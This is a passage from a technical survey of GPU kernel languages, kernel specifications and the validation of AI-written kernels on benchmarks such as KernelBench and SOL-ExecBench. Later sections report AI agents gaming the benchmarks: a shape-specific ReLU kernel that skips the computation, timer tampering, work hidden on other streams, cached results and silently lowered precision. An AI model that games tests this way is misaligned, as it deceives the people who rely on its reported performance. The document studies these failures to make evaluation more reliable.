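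None of these languages offers Halide's guarantee, because the kernel has no separate algorithm for the compiler to preserve. Checking that the kernel matches a reference implementation therefore requires tests or a proof. Driscoll and colleagues designed their equivalence checker to work on PTX, so it does not depend on the kernel's source language and could be applied to TileLang's output.

### SLOTHY: readable assembly and a solver

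Assembly can also have a readable version and a fast one. In *Fast and Clean: Auditable high-performance assembly via constraint solving*, Abdulrahman, Becker and colleagues present SLOTHY, a tool that produces the fast version from the readable one. The programmer chooses the algorithm and instructions and writes them in a clear order. SLOTHY then chooses a faster order, assigns registers, and overlaps successive iterations of a loop.

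In this simplified example, the readable version is on the left:

```text
load a            load a
add  s, s, a      load b
load b            add  s, s, a
add  t, t, b      add  t, t, b
```

Suppose the processor starts at most one instruction per cycle, in the order given, and can use a loaded value three cycles after the load starts. The version on the left waits for each load in turn, so it starts its last addition in cycle 8, compared with cycle 5 for the version on the right.

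Anyone can see that both versions give the same result when there are only four instructions, but few people could with hundreds of instructions from different rounds of a loop. SLOTHY describes the scheduling problem to a constraint solver, a program that looks for the best solution that obeys a set of rules. For example, an instruction can't run before one whose result it needs, and two values in use at the same time can't share a register. A model of the processor supplies the delays. If a delay in the model is wrong, the code may be slower, but its result doesn't change.

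The researchers tested SLOTHY on four Arm processors, using Fourier transforms and core routines from three cryptographic schemes. Its output was at least as fast as the best earlier code in every case. Programmers could therefore write a readable version without losing speed, though they still had to write it in assembly and someone had to model each processor. They can maintain the readable version and rerun the solver after a change, and cryptographers can prove the reordered output correct instead of trusting the solver.

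### What tile languages cost in speed

Yadav and colleagues wrote the same matrix multiplication in several ways and ran it on three recent GPUs. The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 to Blackwell. These are the results for 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in a 16-bit format, as a share of cuBLAS's speed:

| Version | Lines in the kernel | H100 | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 |
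|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | 1 (a library call) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Triton | 53 | 76% | 62% | 101% |
| cuTile | 22 | not supported | 52% | 79% |
| CUDA with tensor cores | 123 | 26% | 12% | 51% |
| CUDA without tensor cores | 32 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The two tile languages outperform the hand-written CUDA kernel with less than half the code. But that kernel is a weak baseline because it uses WMMA, an older interface in which a single warp of 32 threads controls each tensor core operation. The newest instructions involve 128 threads on Hopper and 256 on Blackwell, as Guan, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *TLX*. An expert would use those, so cuBLAS is a better measure of what low-level code can do. Triton's performance is 38% below that of cuBLAS on the B200 and equal to it on the RTX PRO 6000. On the H100, the gap was 24% at this matrix size but only 2% for matrices half as wide.

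The results for attention varied even more. On sequences of 4,096 tokens, a 60-line cuTile kernel ran 2.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, a CUDA library, on the B200, but only 53% as fast on the RTX PRO 6000. Yadav and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA has mostly optimized cuTile's compiler for the B200. FlashAttention-2 also predates these chips, which makes the B200 speedup less meaningful. The cuTile kernel peaked at about 1,007 trillion operations per second. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports a peak of 1,582 trillion for the newer FlashAttention-4 on a B200, though on longer sequences.

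A fairer comparison on an older GPU comes from Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025), in *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning*. They compared two versions of a normalization kernel on an A100, the GPU for which programmers had mainly optimized the CUDA version. The Triton version had 96 lines and the CUDA version 159. Triton reached 91% to 98% of CUDA's speed in most cases, but only 60% to 90% on small inputs, where its compiler missed optimizations for 16-bit numbers. Their Triton attention kernel, with about 1,100 lines, ran at between 78% and 230% of the speed of the FlashAttention library. (The library has 69,197 lines, but it covers many more cases, so the difference in length says little about a single kernel.)

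Reaching that speed took up to 24 hours of autotuning per GPU. When the researchers used the best settings for an AMD GPU on the A100, or the A100's best settings on the AMD GPU, the kernel lost at least 20% of its speed and sometimes far more.

Triton code can also need a lot of work before it is fast. In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025), the first version reached 19.7% of the performance of FlashAttention-3 on an H100, measured on a complete language model answering one request at a time. The researchers then made three main changes:

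- They grouped parts of the computation that use the same data, so the kernel loads that data once.
- They split long sequences among more thread blocks.
- They fixed the number of blocks, which let the server record the launch and replay it, avoiding 100 to 300 microseconds of overhead each time.

With these changes and some tuned settings, the Triton version reached 98.6% to 105.9% of FlashAttention-3's performance. The final code is longer and more complicated than the first version, but the complexity is in how it divides up the attention computation, not in what each thread does.

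For these GPUs and operators, using a tile language reduces speed by anywhere from nothing to about half. The loss tends to be largest where the hardware is new or the competing library has had years of tuning.

Tile languages can also make it hard to see why code is slow. *TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares 45 operators written in both Triton and cuTile, with matching algorithms, on a B200. In one kernel that writes values to computed positions, the cuTile version executed 17.3 times as many instructions as the Triton version. The cuTile compiler had added instructions to handle negative numbers in integer divisions, although negative numbers could not occur there. In a matrix multiplication, cuTile ran up to 1.55 times as fast as Triton because it could use larger tiles and so fetched about half as much data. Both differences are hard to see in the source code, and choosing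 other tile sizes would not have removed the extra instructions.

### Why experts still go lower

Guan and colleagues explain why new GPUs cause trouble for Triton. Recent chips have separate units for moving data and multiplying matrices that can work at the same time. The fastest kernels give different groups of warps different jobs, so that one group fetches the next tile while another multiplies the current one. Triton normally has all the warps of a block run the same program, so its compiler would have to divide the work among them automatically, and its developers need time to add support for this on each new generation of hardware.

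Experts who can't wait use a lower-level language. PyTorch reports that FlashAttention-3, written for Hopper, did not work on Blackwell because NVIDIA had replaced the tensor core instructions it used. Its successor, FlashAttention-4, uses CuTe DSL. According to *Triton for MTIA* (2026), such languages expose more of the hardware in exchange for a higher performance ceiling.

TLX, the system Guan and colleagues built at Meta, is meant to limit how much code has to change. It extends Triton so that a programmer can keep using tile operations for the arithmetic and spell out what each warp group does only where necessary. In a small example, one group puts data into a shared buffer and signals that the buffer is full. Another waits for that signal, uses the data and signals that the buffer is empty. The waits and signals appear in the source, so a reader has to check that they match. If they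 don't, a group could read stale data or wait forever.

Code written at this middle level can be fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell* compares an attention kernel written in TLX with FlashAttention-4 on a B200. The TLX kernel was about 13% faster when every token attends to every other, and 1.5% slower when tokens attend only to earlier ones. The two kernels compute softmax differently, so the speedup can't be attributed to TLX alone.

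Sometimes only one kernel in a large system needs to be written at the lower level. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a Triton kernel that computes part of the gradient for attention. Better data loading cut its time on sequences of 64,000 tokens from 97 to 76.5 milliseconds. A new version in CuTe DSL took 46.7 milliseconds, which is 1.63 times as fast as the improved Triton kernel. The change raised the full model's throughput by 4.4%, which may justify a kernel that is harder to work with in a large training run.

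For many other kernels, there is much less to gain. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that two language models spent 80% to 86% of their running time in cuBLAS matrix multiplications and FlashAttention. If every other kernel took 10% longer because its developers had chosen a readable language, either model would take at most 2% longer to run.

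### Language models writing in these languages

GPT-5 wrote a faster matrix multiplication in Triton than in CUDA, as the previous section described. Other experiments also favor higher-level languages, at least for weaker models. Agarwal and colleagues kept the model, prompts and tests the same and changed only the language. None of the model's first attempts were correct in CUDA, while 10.7% were correct in Triton. The Triton figure matches their result for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model. In CUDA, 80% of the failures were compile errors in the code that surrounds the kernel, so the model rarely got as far as the GPU logic. In Triton, it failed on indexing and masks, which Triton leaves to the programmer. GPT-5.6 wrote correct Triton kernels for 91.1% of the problems and kernels faster than PyTorch for 39.3%. The study gives no CUDA result for GPT-5.6.

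Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA designed μCUTLASS, a small language for AI models to use. Most programs are 10 to 20 lines long and specify the operation, the number format, the tile sizes and any steps to fuse with the main one. A compiler rejects invalid combinations and turns valid ones into code based on CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library of templates for fast matrix kernels. The models had never seen the language, so its rules had to fit in the prompt.

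The researchers gave three models 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench problems on an H100. The table shows average speedups over PyTorch, after the researchers removed kernels that had cheated:

| Model | Writing CUDA or CUTLASS directly | Writing μCUTLASS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | 2.85 |

Without μCUTLASS, GPT-5-mini solved 52 of the problems, but only 13 of its kernels beat PyTorch, so it struggled mostly with speed. μCUTLASS helped every model, by a factor of 3.2 for the weakest and 1.4 for the strongest. Part of the gain probably comes from the expert-written templates behind it.

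Concise high-level languages aren't all equally easy for models to write. Cui and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write their 45 operators in Triton and cuTile, with up to ten rounds of feedback. In Triton, each model produced a correct kernel that beat PyTorch for 38 operators. In cuTile, GPT-5.5 did so for 36 operators and used 27% more tokens than in Triton, while Opus 4.7 did so for 33 and used 59% more. This may be because the models saw less cuTile code in training, though the experiment can't confirm it.

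The strongest systems of late 2026 often write low-level code when speed is the only goal. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), AI agents chose a language for each operator, using Triton where quick changes and maintainability mattered and CUDA where speed depended on direct control of memory and instructions. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes 235 AI-written kernels for Blackwell, made to compete for the fastest times on a set of public problems. 214 of them are in CUDA and only 6 in Triton. The median length is about 7,000 lines, and 94% contain PTX. All 78 that held first place on November 10, 2026, were in CUDA or CuTe DSL. Other AI systems skip the compiler and translate Triton code themselves, as in *AI as a Compiler* (2026).

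These counts show which languages a system favors when nobody asks for readable code, but they don't measure how much speed its kernels would lose if written in Triton. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) suggests how little speed a very long kernel can gain. Its AI system wrote an attention kernel for Blackwell as a single CUDA file of 10,200 lines, without NVIDIA's libraries. Measured against the fastest existing kernel for each case, it was 1.07 times as fast.

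## A slow, readable version kept as the specification

Few people could check a 10,200-line attention kernel by reading it, but the function it computes fits in two lines of PyTorch:

```python
scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / math.sqrt(d)
out = torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1) @ v
```

Developers can keep these lines next to the kernel as its reference implementation. People read the reference to learn what the kernel should compute, and automated tests compare the kernel with it. For AI-written kernels, the comparison is usually a short differential test. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), for example, uses five random inputs, as KernelBench does.

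The reference can also be an old program. In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026), an agent translated the atmospheric model NICAM from Fortran to C++ one module at a time. It ran each new routine on inputs saved from the Fortran version and compared the outputs. A person then reviewed the test results and the main structural decisions, such as the order of routine calls, before the agent continued. *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) takes a similar approach. A Fortran program that long is hard to read as a specification, but it can still serve as the reference because its users already rely on its results.

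### Test oracle or formal specification

The reference serves as an oracle in tests, supplying the right answer for each input tried, and as a formal specification in proofs, defining the right answer for every permitted input.

Testing a kernel against the reference can miss errors that a proof would catch, even for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's standard test inputs lie between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a kernel by GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. It passed with a measured speedup of 374×. A proof against the same one-line reference would have failed, because for inputs of that shape the kernel leaves −1 unchanged, while the reference replaces it with 0.

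A proof needs more from its authors than a test does. They have to state which inputs are permitted and whether the arithmetic is exact or rounded. (A later section covers how such proofs work for GPU kernels.)

### What a reference leaves unsaid

A reference gives an output for every input it can run on, but it doesn't show which of its properties the kernel has to share. Someone has to decide these separately:

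| Property | Open question |
|---|---|
| Shapes | Which sizes must the kernel handle, and should it report an error for the others? |
| Aliasing | May two buffers overlap in memory, and may the kernel overwrite its input? |
| Special values | Must the kernel treat infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of 0/0) as the reference does? |
| Other memory | What may the kernel read or change besides its inputs and output? |
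| Determinism | Must two runs on the same input agree in every bit? |
| Gradients | Must the kernel also work in training? PyTorch derives gradients from the reference automatically, but not from a custom kernel. |

The answers can determine whether a kernel is correct. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for cumulative products, in which each output is the product of all the numbers so far. The kernel first fills the output with zeros, then stops as soon as the running product reaches exactly zero. This is correct for finite numbers, since zero times any of them is zero. But zero times infinity is NaN, so the kernel is wrong if an infinity comes later in the row. Two AI judges in *KernelBench-Verified* classed the kernel as a hack. If the task had ruled out infinities and NaN, stopping early would be a legitimate optimization.

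Another GPT-5.5 kernel has a loop that always runs over 64 channels, which lets the compiler unroll it and keep the values in registers. *KernelBench-Verified* accepts this as normal CUDA practice and, like KernelBench, keeps the shapes fixed. An engineer who later reuses the kernel with 128 channels needs to know that the loop covers only 64.

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes writing such decisions down in a contract with eight parts, including the reference, the permitted inputs, the tolerance and the test procedure. The paper's example is "FP8 attention", which is attention on 8-bit numbers. Two kernels can fit that description and still give different results, because it leaves open which 8-bit format they use and how precisely they add up intermediate results.

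For FlashAttention-3, Veit writes separate contracts for accuracy, shapes and determinism, since a kernel can satisfy one and break another. The shape contract covers vectors of length 64, 128 or 256 and requires an error message for any other length. A kernel that accepts length 96 and returns the same wrong numbers every time satisfies the determinism contract but breaks the shape contract. Veit cites a measurement in which forcing determinism reduced the throughput of FlashAttention-3's gradient computation by up to 37.9%, so a developer who doesn't need determinism would want to state that in the contract.

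Comparing outputs also doesn't reveal every illegal memory access. Veit cites an experiment in which an AMD GPU let about 1,700 out-of-bounds accesses pass silently, while NVIDIA and Intel GPUs reported errors.

### KernelMutate: trying other inputs

A validator is a program that accepts or rejects generated kernels. Two studies from November 2026, led by the same researchers, measured what validators miss. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 838 published AI-generated CUDA implementations of KernelBench tasks. They first ran five random inputs in 32-bit precision, which accepted 548 implementations, rejected 177 and could not decide on 113. They then tried other inputs, including zeros, very large numbers and mixed signs, as well as two 16-bit number formats. These are the results for the 548 accepted implementations:

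| Finding | Implementations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A failure on 32-bit inputs | 136 | 25% |
| A failure only on 16-bit inputs | 362 | 66% |
| A finding only by other validation tools | 12 | 2% |
| Nothing found | 38 | 7% |

The 16-bit failures mostly reflect missing documentation. In 359 of the 362 cases, the implementation could not run on 16-bit numbers at all, and in most cases its publisher had never promised that it would.

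The 32-bit failures are more worrying. One implementation of ReLU returned the right output but also overwrote its input, changing about half of 1.6 billion values, whereas the reference leaves its input unchanged. The usual test could not catch this because its input contains no negative numbers, so ReLU has no values to change.

Still, the 25% figure is not a defect rate, because the researchers chose the permitted inputs and some failures involve extreme values that a user might never supply. On a separate set of 16 kernels that another researcher had labeled correct, the full test suite flagged seven, all on numbers close to the largest the format can hold.

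Running more tests of the same kind finds few additional failures. Across all 838 implementations, five random inputs exposed 177 failures and 32 exposed 179. When the 32 inputs included zeros, extreme magnitudes and unusual values at the edges, they exposed 309. Li and colleagues also planted small faults in working kernels. Of the 616 faults shown to change the results, the five-input test missed 77, and specially structured inputs exposed 69 of those. They could not determine whether another 450 planted faults changed the results.

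A test can pass without running the new kernel. One implementation of the network MobileNetV1 contained a custom CUDA function, but its published entry point called only ordinary PyTorch layers. The implementation passed all 24 scored tests. When the researchers called the custom function directly, it returned an array of the wrong shape because the code left out the batch dimension and the reduction in image size.

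### KernelAudit: checking the validators

The companion study, *KernelAudit* by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), divides a task's requirements into correct outputs, custom code where the task demands it, and timing that covers all the work. The researchers audited six validators on 716 kernels, including some they had built as controls.

The requirement for custom code is the hardest to check from outputs. If a task requires a new matrix multiplication and the candidate calls cuBLAS instead, the result is correct, so comparing outputs won't reveal the substitution at any tolerance. The audit therefore replaces the suspected library call's result with random noise. If the final output changes, the candidate depended on that call. A second check looks for any of 23,666 listed GPU functions from NVIDIA's libraries. Four of the six validators, as the researchers ran them, had no such check.

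The audit reached a verdict on 569 kernels. Depending on the validator, 51.7% to 66.9% of those it had accepted failed the audit, mostly for using a library. In the two main collections, only 4% to 10% of the accepted kernels produced wrong outputs.

The library figures depend heavily on the contract. The ban on libraries for the core computation was largely the study's own policy, and the original prompts for the main collections did not generally ban them. In one handwritten kernel, NVIDIA's library did 99.6% of the GPU work. The kernel failed the audit, but two human reviewers passed it because its matrix multiplications were described as unchanged. Using labels from reviewers who allowed declared library calls, Li and colleagues estimate that 44% to 52% of accepted kernels in the main collections had a defect, compared with 56% to 71% under the audit's rules. *A Contract-Grade Verifier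 for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), a larger audit with a different contract, reports violations in 62.1% of 2,638 accepted kernels.

Validators also make the opposite mistake, and rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit. A stricter check leaves fewer kernels to use. When the researchers chose kernels by audit results, they obtained one for only 62 of 232 tasks (27%), and reviewers found at most two of those kernels faulty. The six validators supplied kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but reviewers found faults in 15% to 41% of those kernels.

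One kernel in the audit was correct on the first call but wrong on the second and third, with three quarters of its output outside the tolerance. It would pass a test that calls each kernel only once.

### When the reference is wrong

Three KernelBench problems have reference implementations that always return zero. One reduces each row to its maximum and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself. Another limits every value to at most zero and then to at least zero. The third normalizes its data to a mean of zero and then computes the mean. GPT-5.5 detected this in all three and wrote code that returns zeros, for measured speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x.

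The references specify an output of zero, so neither better tests nor a proof would have caught these kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* ran all 250 references with three random seeds on four kinds of input, looked for outputs that never changed, and removed the affected problems.

In other problems, the reference is sound but the test inputs reveal little about whether the generated code is correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of relu(x − 2), which is zero for every x between 0 and 1. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) filters out problems whose outputs barely vary. It also uses a language model to find references that do redundant work, but *KernelFoundry* (2026) notes that the model was sometimes wrong.

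A subtler case is KernelBench's hinge loss, an error measure for classifiers. The reference multiplies a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of predictions by a list of 32,768 targets. It generates one target per row, but PyTorch's rules match the targets to columns. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 matched them to rows, and both AI judges marked it incorrect. The kernel does differ from the reference, but the mistake is arguably in the reference. The problem is hard to notice because the matrix is square, so the targets fit either way, and averaging about a billion random entries gives nearly the same result.

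Developers often ask a language model to write the reference too, and the model may make the same mistake in both the reference and the kernel. For example, when normalizing a row of numbers, it might wrongly divide by n − 1 instead of n to compute the variance. The two versions will then agree on every input, and a proof of their equivalence will succeed. An independent reference reduces this risk. In *KernelAudit*, the researchers wrote their own references for 89 Triton kernels and cross-checked them on a CPU. A program that people wrote before the model existed is also independent.

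### Recovering a specification from fast code

Sometimes only the fast version exists. Verified lifting recovers a readable specification from it and proves that the two match. This loop, for example, adds up each group of three neighboring numbers:

```c
s = in[0] + in[1] + in[2];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    out[i] = s;
    s = s - in[i] + in[i + 3];
}
```

A lifting tool would look for a summary such as `out[i] = in[i] + in[i+1] + in[i+2]`. To prove it, the tool needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every round. Here the invariant is that `s` equals `in[i] + in[i+1] + in[i+2]`. It holds when `i` is 0, and each round preserves it by subtracting the oldest number and adding the next one. The proof works for whole numbers but not for rounded arithmetic, where small errors build up. It also assumes that `in` and `out` don't overlap; otherwise the loop could overwrite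 a number before subtracting it.

Researchers have used this method for about a decade, mainly to move old scientific code into languages such as Halide without rewriting it by hand, as *Stencil-Lifting* (2025) explains. In *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (2024), a language model proposes the summary and the invariants, and a separate verifier checks them. The user doesn't have to trust the model, since the verifier should reject a wrong guess. Driscoll and colleagues note that C2TACO, which lifts C code, relies on random tests instead.

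Lifting has also worked below the level of ordinary source code. *Get rid of inline assembly through verification-oriented lifting* (2019) turned assembly inside larger programs into higher-level code and checked each translation. *TensorLift* (2026) recovered instruction descriptions from the circuit designs of two AI accelerators. It proved the core descriptions equivalent to a model extracted from the circuits and tested the rest against simulator data. The recovered descriptions included hardware features that the handwritten ones had left out.

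GPU kernels are harder to lift. Driscoll and colleagues point out that the established tools lift sequential loops. For a GPU kernel, a tool would also have to model shared memory, barriers and possible data races. Another weakness is that a lifted specification describes what the code does, not what its author intended, so any bug in the code will be in the specification too, although a reader may find it more easily there.

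### Geant4: physics as part of the specification

For some programs, a correct replacement can give different outputs from a correct reference. Geant4, a toolkit that simulates particles passing through matter, uses random numbers to decide what happens to each particle. Two correct versions that use those numbers in different orders can give different results for the same particle.

Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate two Geant4 functions from C++ to CUDA. One computes what happens when a photon scatters off an electron, and the other distributes energy and motion among the fragments of an atomic nucleus. The original code and Geant4's specifications defined the expected behavior, which the researchers checked in several ways:

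- On matching inputs, the outputs had to agree within a tolerance. Where required, both versions also had to use the same number of random numbers.
- The results had to obey conservation laws and stay within valid ranges.
- Over many independent samples, selected outputs had to have the same statistical distribution.
- A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, had to show that the GPU processes every input exactly once and with the right sequence of random numbers.

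Conservation laws don't depend on the reference, so checking them can expose a mistake that both versions share. For example, if a photon with an energy of 511 kiloelectronvolts scatters at a right angle off an electron at rest, it must keep half its energy and give the rest to the electron. An earlier GPU project, *Offloading electromagnetic shower transport to GPUs* (2022), also compared physical quantities with Geant4's, such as how far particles traveled in each step.

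The new functions ran 13.78 and 23.54 times as fast as the CPU versions, including data transfers. On the GPU, the photon function processed 14.9% more inputs per second than an expert's version. The code changes were modest. In the nuclear function, the AI system replaced some power calculations with multiplications but kept the original calculation wherever rounding could change a decision.

When a candidate failed, the system recorded the reason and blocked later candidates from repeating that combination of choices. In a separate experiment with a different model, this raised the share of candidates that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%. Jha and colleagues tested only these two functions, not a full simulation. Their proofs cover selected requirements rather than the complete GPU programs.

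## How a measured speedup can be false

The AI-translated Geant4 photon function had a large speedup over the CPU original and only a small one over an expert's GPU version. Both can be correct, because a speedup is a ratio of two times:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{baseline time}}{\text{new time}}$$

This ratio can be misleading if the timing was wrong, the baseline was slower than the code people would otherwise use, or the new kernel skipped some of the work.

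### Errors in the timing

After launching a kernel, the CPU moves on to its next instruction while the GPU works. If a program reads the CPU's clock right after the launch, it measures the time taken to launch the kernel rather than to run it.

Here is an invented example. An old kernel takes 40 microseconds (µs) on the GPU, a new one takes 50, and the CPU needs 5 µs to launch either. The new kernel is slower, but the result depends on where the timing code waits for the GPU:

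| Timing code (invented figures) | Old kernel | New kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits after both kernels | 45 µs | 55 µs | 0.82 |
| Waits after neither | 5 µs | 5 µs | 1 |
| Waits only after the old kernel | 45 µs | 5 µs | 9 |

Programmers usually avoid this mistake with CUDA events, which are markers that the GPU timestamps as it reaches them. But a GPU can work through several queues, called streams, and events in one stream may miss work in another. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists this among the ways AI-written kernels have produced falsely short times. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report in *SOL-ExecBench* that when AI agents worked on NVIDIA's newer benchmark of 235 kernel problems, about 2.5% of the agents' submissions hid work on another stream and 3.3% tampered with critical functions such as the timer.

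Caches can also distort the result. A GPU's L2 cache keeps recently used data on the chip, so a kernel that runs repeatedly on the same input may read part of it from the cache. In a real program, other kernels would have run in between and replaced that data. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) lists L2 use and power consumption as things to consider when timing kernels. Before each timed run, SOL-ExecBench overwrites a 256-megabyte buffer to clear the cache and copies the inputs to new addresses.

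The CPU has caches as well, and they can make a new kernel look slower than it is. Arellano, in *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, timed a reference kernel on a B200 at 16.39 µs and then compiled a new one. Compiling took about 30 seconds, during which Linux moved the program to another CPU core. That core's cache held none of the data needed for launching kernels, so the new kernel took 23.64 µs at first and 18.45 µs after ten warm-up runs. Without the warm-up, it would have appeared 44% slower than the reference instead of 13%. (The post describes the warmed-up kernel as 12% faster, but its own timings show that it was slower.)

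GPUs also change their clock speed while they run. Ujeniya found that an A40 lowered its clock during a large matrix multiplication because it reached its 300-watt power limit. Agarwal and colleagues wrongly withdrew a real speedup because their timing loop paused between runs, which let the clock speed drop. NVIDIA provides commands that lock the clock, and SOL-ExecBench fixes it at 1,500 megahertz on a B200.

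On small problems, launching the kernel can take up much of the measured time. NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* shows an average launch delay of 2.61 µs on one of its servers. KernelBench's ReLU problem originally took 13 µs on an H100, so a delay of that size would be a fifth of the total. Better code inside the kernel can't reduce this delay, so a good kernel and a mediocre one can get similar scores. The Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the problem until it took 6.97 ms, and aimed for 1 to 15 ms on all the problems in the first two levels.

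Finally, a few runs are not enough, especially when a system times thousands of candidates and keeps the fastest. It will tend to pick one whose measured time was too low by chance, so the winner should be timed again. When Agarwal and colleagues did this with 100 runs per kernel, three claimed speedups disappeared. SOL-ExecBench uses ten warm-up runs and 50 timed ones, and does this three times.

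Speedups can vary more because an AI system writes a different kernel on each run than because of timing noise. *KernelShift* (2026), which tests CPU kernels, found that remeasuring a kernel on a new machine typically changed its speedup by about 1%. When the same AI agent was run three times, the speedups of the kernels it produced typically varied by 9.7%. If one system beats another by 5% on a kernel after a single run of each, the difference may be due to chance.

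### Slow baselines and TF32

A baseline includes its build and run settings as well as its code. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has AI agents speed up whole CPU programs, reports that identical source code ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline's speed, depending on how the researchers built and ran it.

For matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs, an important setting is TF32. An ordinary 32-bit number stores its fraction in 23 bits. In TF32 mode, tensor cores keep the same range but use only 10 bits of the fraction. The rounding error in each input therefore rises from at most about 1 part in 17 million to about 1 part in 2,000, which neural networks usually tolerate. Large multiplications can run up to eight times as fast. PyTorch leaves the mode off by default, and one line turns it on:

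```python
torch.set_float32_matmul_precision('high')
```

KernelBench's standard baseline leaves TF32 off, so a model can get a large speedup by calling cuBLAS, the library PyTorch already uses, with TF32 turned on. If the test's tolerance permits TF32 rounding in the new kernel, the baseline should be allowed to use TF32 too.

*KernelBench-Verified*, by researchers at Meta and Stanford, measured how much this matters. In May 2026 they gave seven models a single prompt for each problem, with no error messages or timings to learn from. They took five answers per problem and kept the fastest correct one. Then they turned on TF32 in the baseline and tested each kernel on four sets of inputs that the models had not been told about:

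| Hidden inputs | Mistakes they can expose |
|---|---|
| The original numbers, from 0 to 1 | Ordinary errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the input |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Numbers that vanish to zero, and division by very small ones |
| Multiplied by −1 | Code that assumes positive inputs |

The hidden inputs only decided whether a kernel was correct. The researchers took all timings on the original inputs.

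The corrections lowered the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch overall. This average is a geometric mean, in which a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out. The effect of each correction depended on the type of problem. On Level 2, which has many matrix multiplications, the TF32 baseline lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85. On the single operations of Level 1, the hidden inputs lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

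The researchers also counted the problems on which a correction made a clear difference for at least one model. The TF32 baseline alone did so on 21.2% of the 250 problems, cutting a model's speedup by half or more. The hidden inputs alone did so on 11.6%, exposing an incorrect kernel that had passed the standard test. Both corrections made a difference on 2.4%.

The TF32 correction may go too far. The researchers replaced the baseline's time but kept the rest of KernelBench's procedure. A new kernel that used cuBLAS for matrix multiplication without turning on TF32 was therefore probably running at full precision while being compared with a baseline that used TF32. They acknowledge that the change penalizes kernels that rely on cuBLAS, and consider this intended.

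Their test in BF16, a 16-bit format, avoids the problem because both sides use tensor cores by default. GPT-5.5 had an average speedup of 1.63 on Level 2 in that test. On one problem, a multiplication followed by four smaller steps, its speedup was 0.21 against the TF32 baseline and 1.70 in BF16. The researchers say the multiplication takes up more of the total time in TF32, so combining the other steps saves relatively little. That would explain a small gain, but it doesn't explain why the kernel was almost five times slower than the TF32 baseline.

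In another respect, the baseline was easy to beat, because the researchers compared the kernels with PyTorch's eager mode rather than `torch.compile`. They expect that using `torch.compile` would have widened the gap on Levels 2 and 3.

An average speedup also depends on which kernels it includes, as with GEAK's repaired kernels. When the researchers made the tolerance ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's average on Level 1 rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although no kernel had become faster. The stricter test had rejected kernels for 16 of the 100 problems, mostly slow ones that add up long lists of numbers.

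### Work that the kernel skips

In an extreme case of skipped work, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel scored a 374× speedup by returning its input unchanged. It computed ReLU properly for every shape except the one in the test, so trying more shapes would not have exposed the shortcut, but the negated inputs did.

One such kernel can noticeably affect a benchmark's average. Among 100 problems, replacing a kernel that only matches PyTorch with one that scores 374 raises the geometric mean by about 6%. It raises an ordinary average by 3.73, enough to make a set of kernels with no speedup appear almost five times as fast as PyTorch.

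Agents working on SOL-ExecBench found other ways to skip work. Some saved the result during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. The most common violation, found in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate in a lower precision than the problem allowed and convert the result back. In total, Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of submissions for cheating.

### Later results from AI agents

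*KernelBench-Verified* tested single answers from models that are no longer the newest, so its result of 0.88 does not show the limit of what AI can do. Agarwal and colleagues later tested GPT-5.6 on 56 Level 1 problems in BF16. They compared each kernel with the fastest of three baselines, including `torch.compile`, and confirmed speedups on 22 problems, with a median of 1.235 and a maximum of 3.057.

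Systems that can test and revise their code do much better. *CompoundingKernel*, an Amazon system that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 4.40 times the speed of SOL-ExecBench's baseline on 209 problems in November 2026, as timed on NVIDIA's site. The baseline is PyTorch code that AI agents had already optimized, so it is harder to beat than the reference implementation. *ForgeKernel* (2026) averaged 5.54 times the baseline's speed on the benchmark's other 26 problems, and specifies that the comparison is with this baseline, not the reference implementation.

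Even for these systems, the number depends on how someone measures it. *CompoundingKernel* gives three averages for nearly the same set of kernels, all 235 as they stood on November 10:

| GPU clock | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
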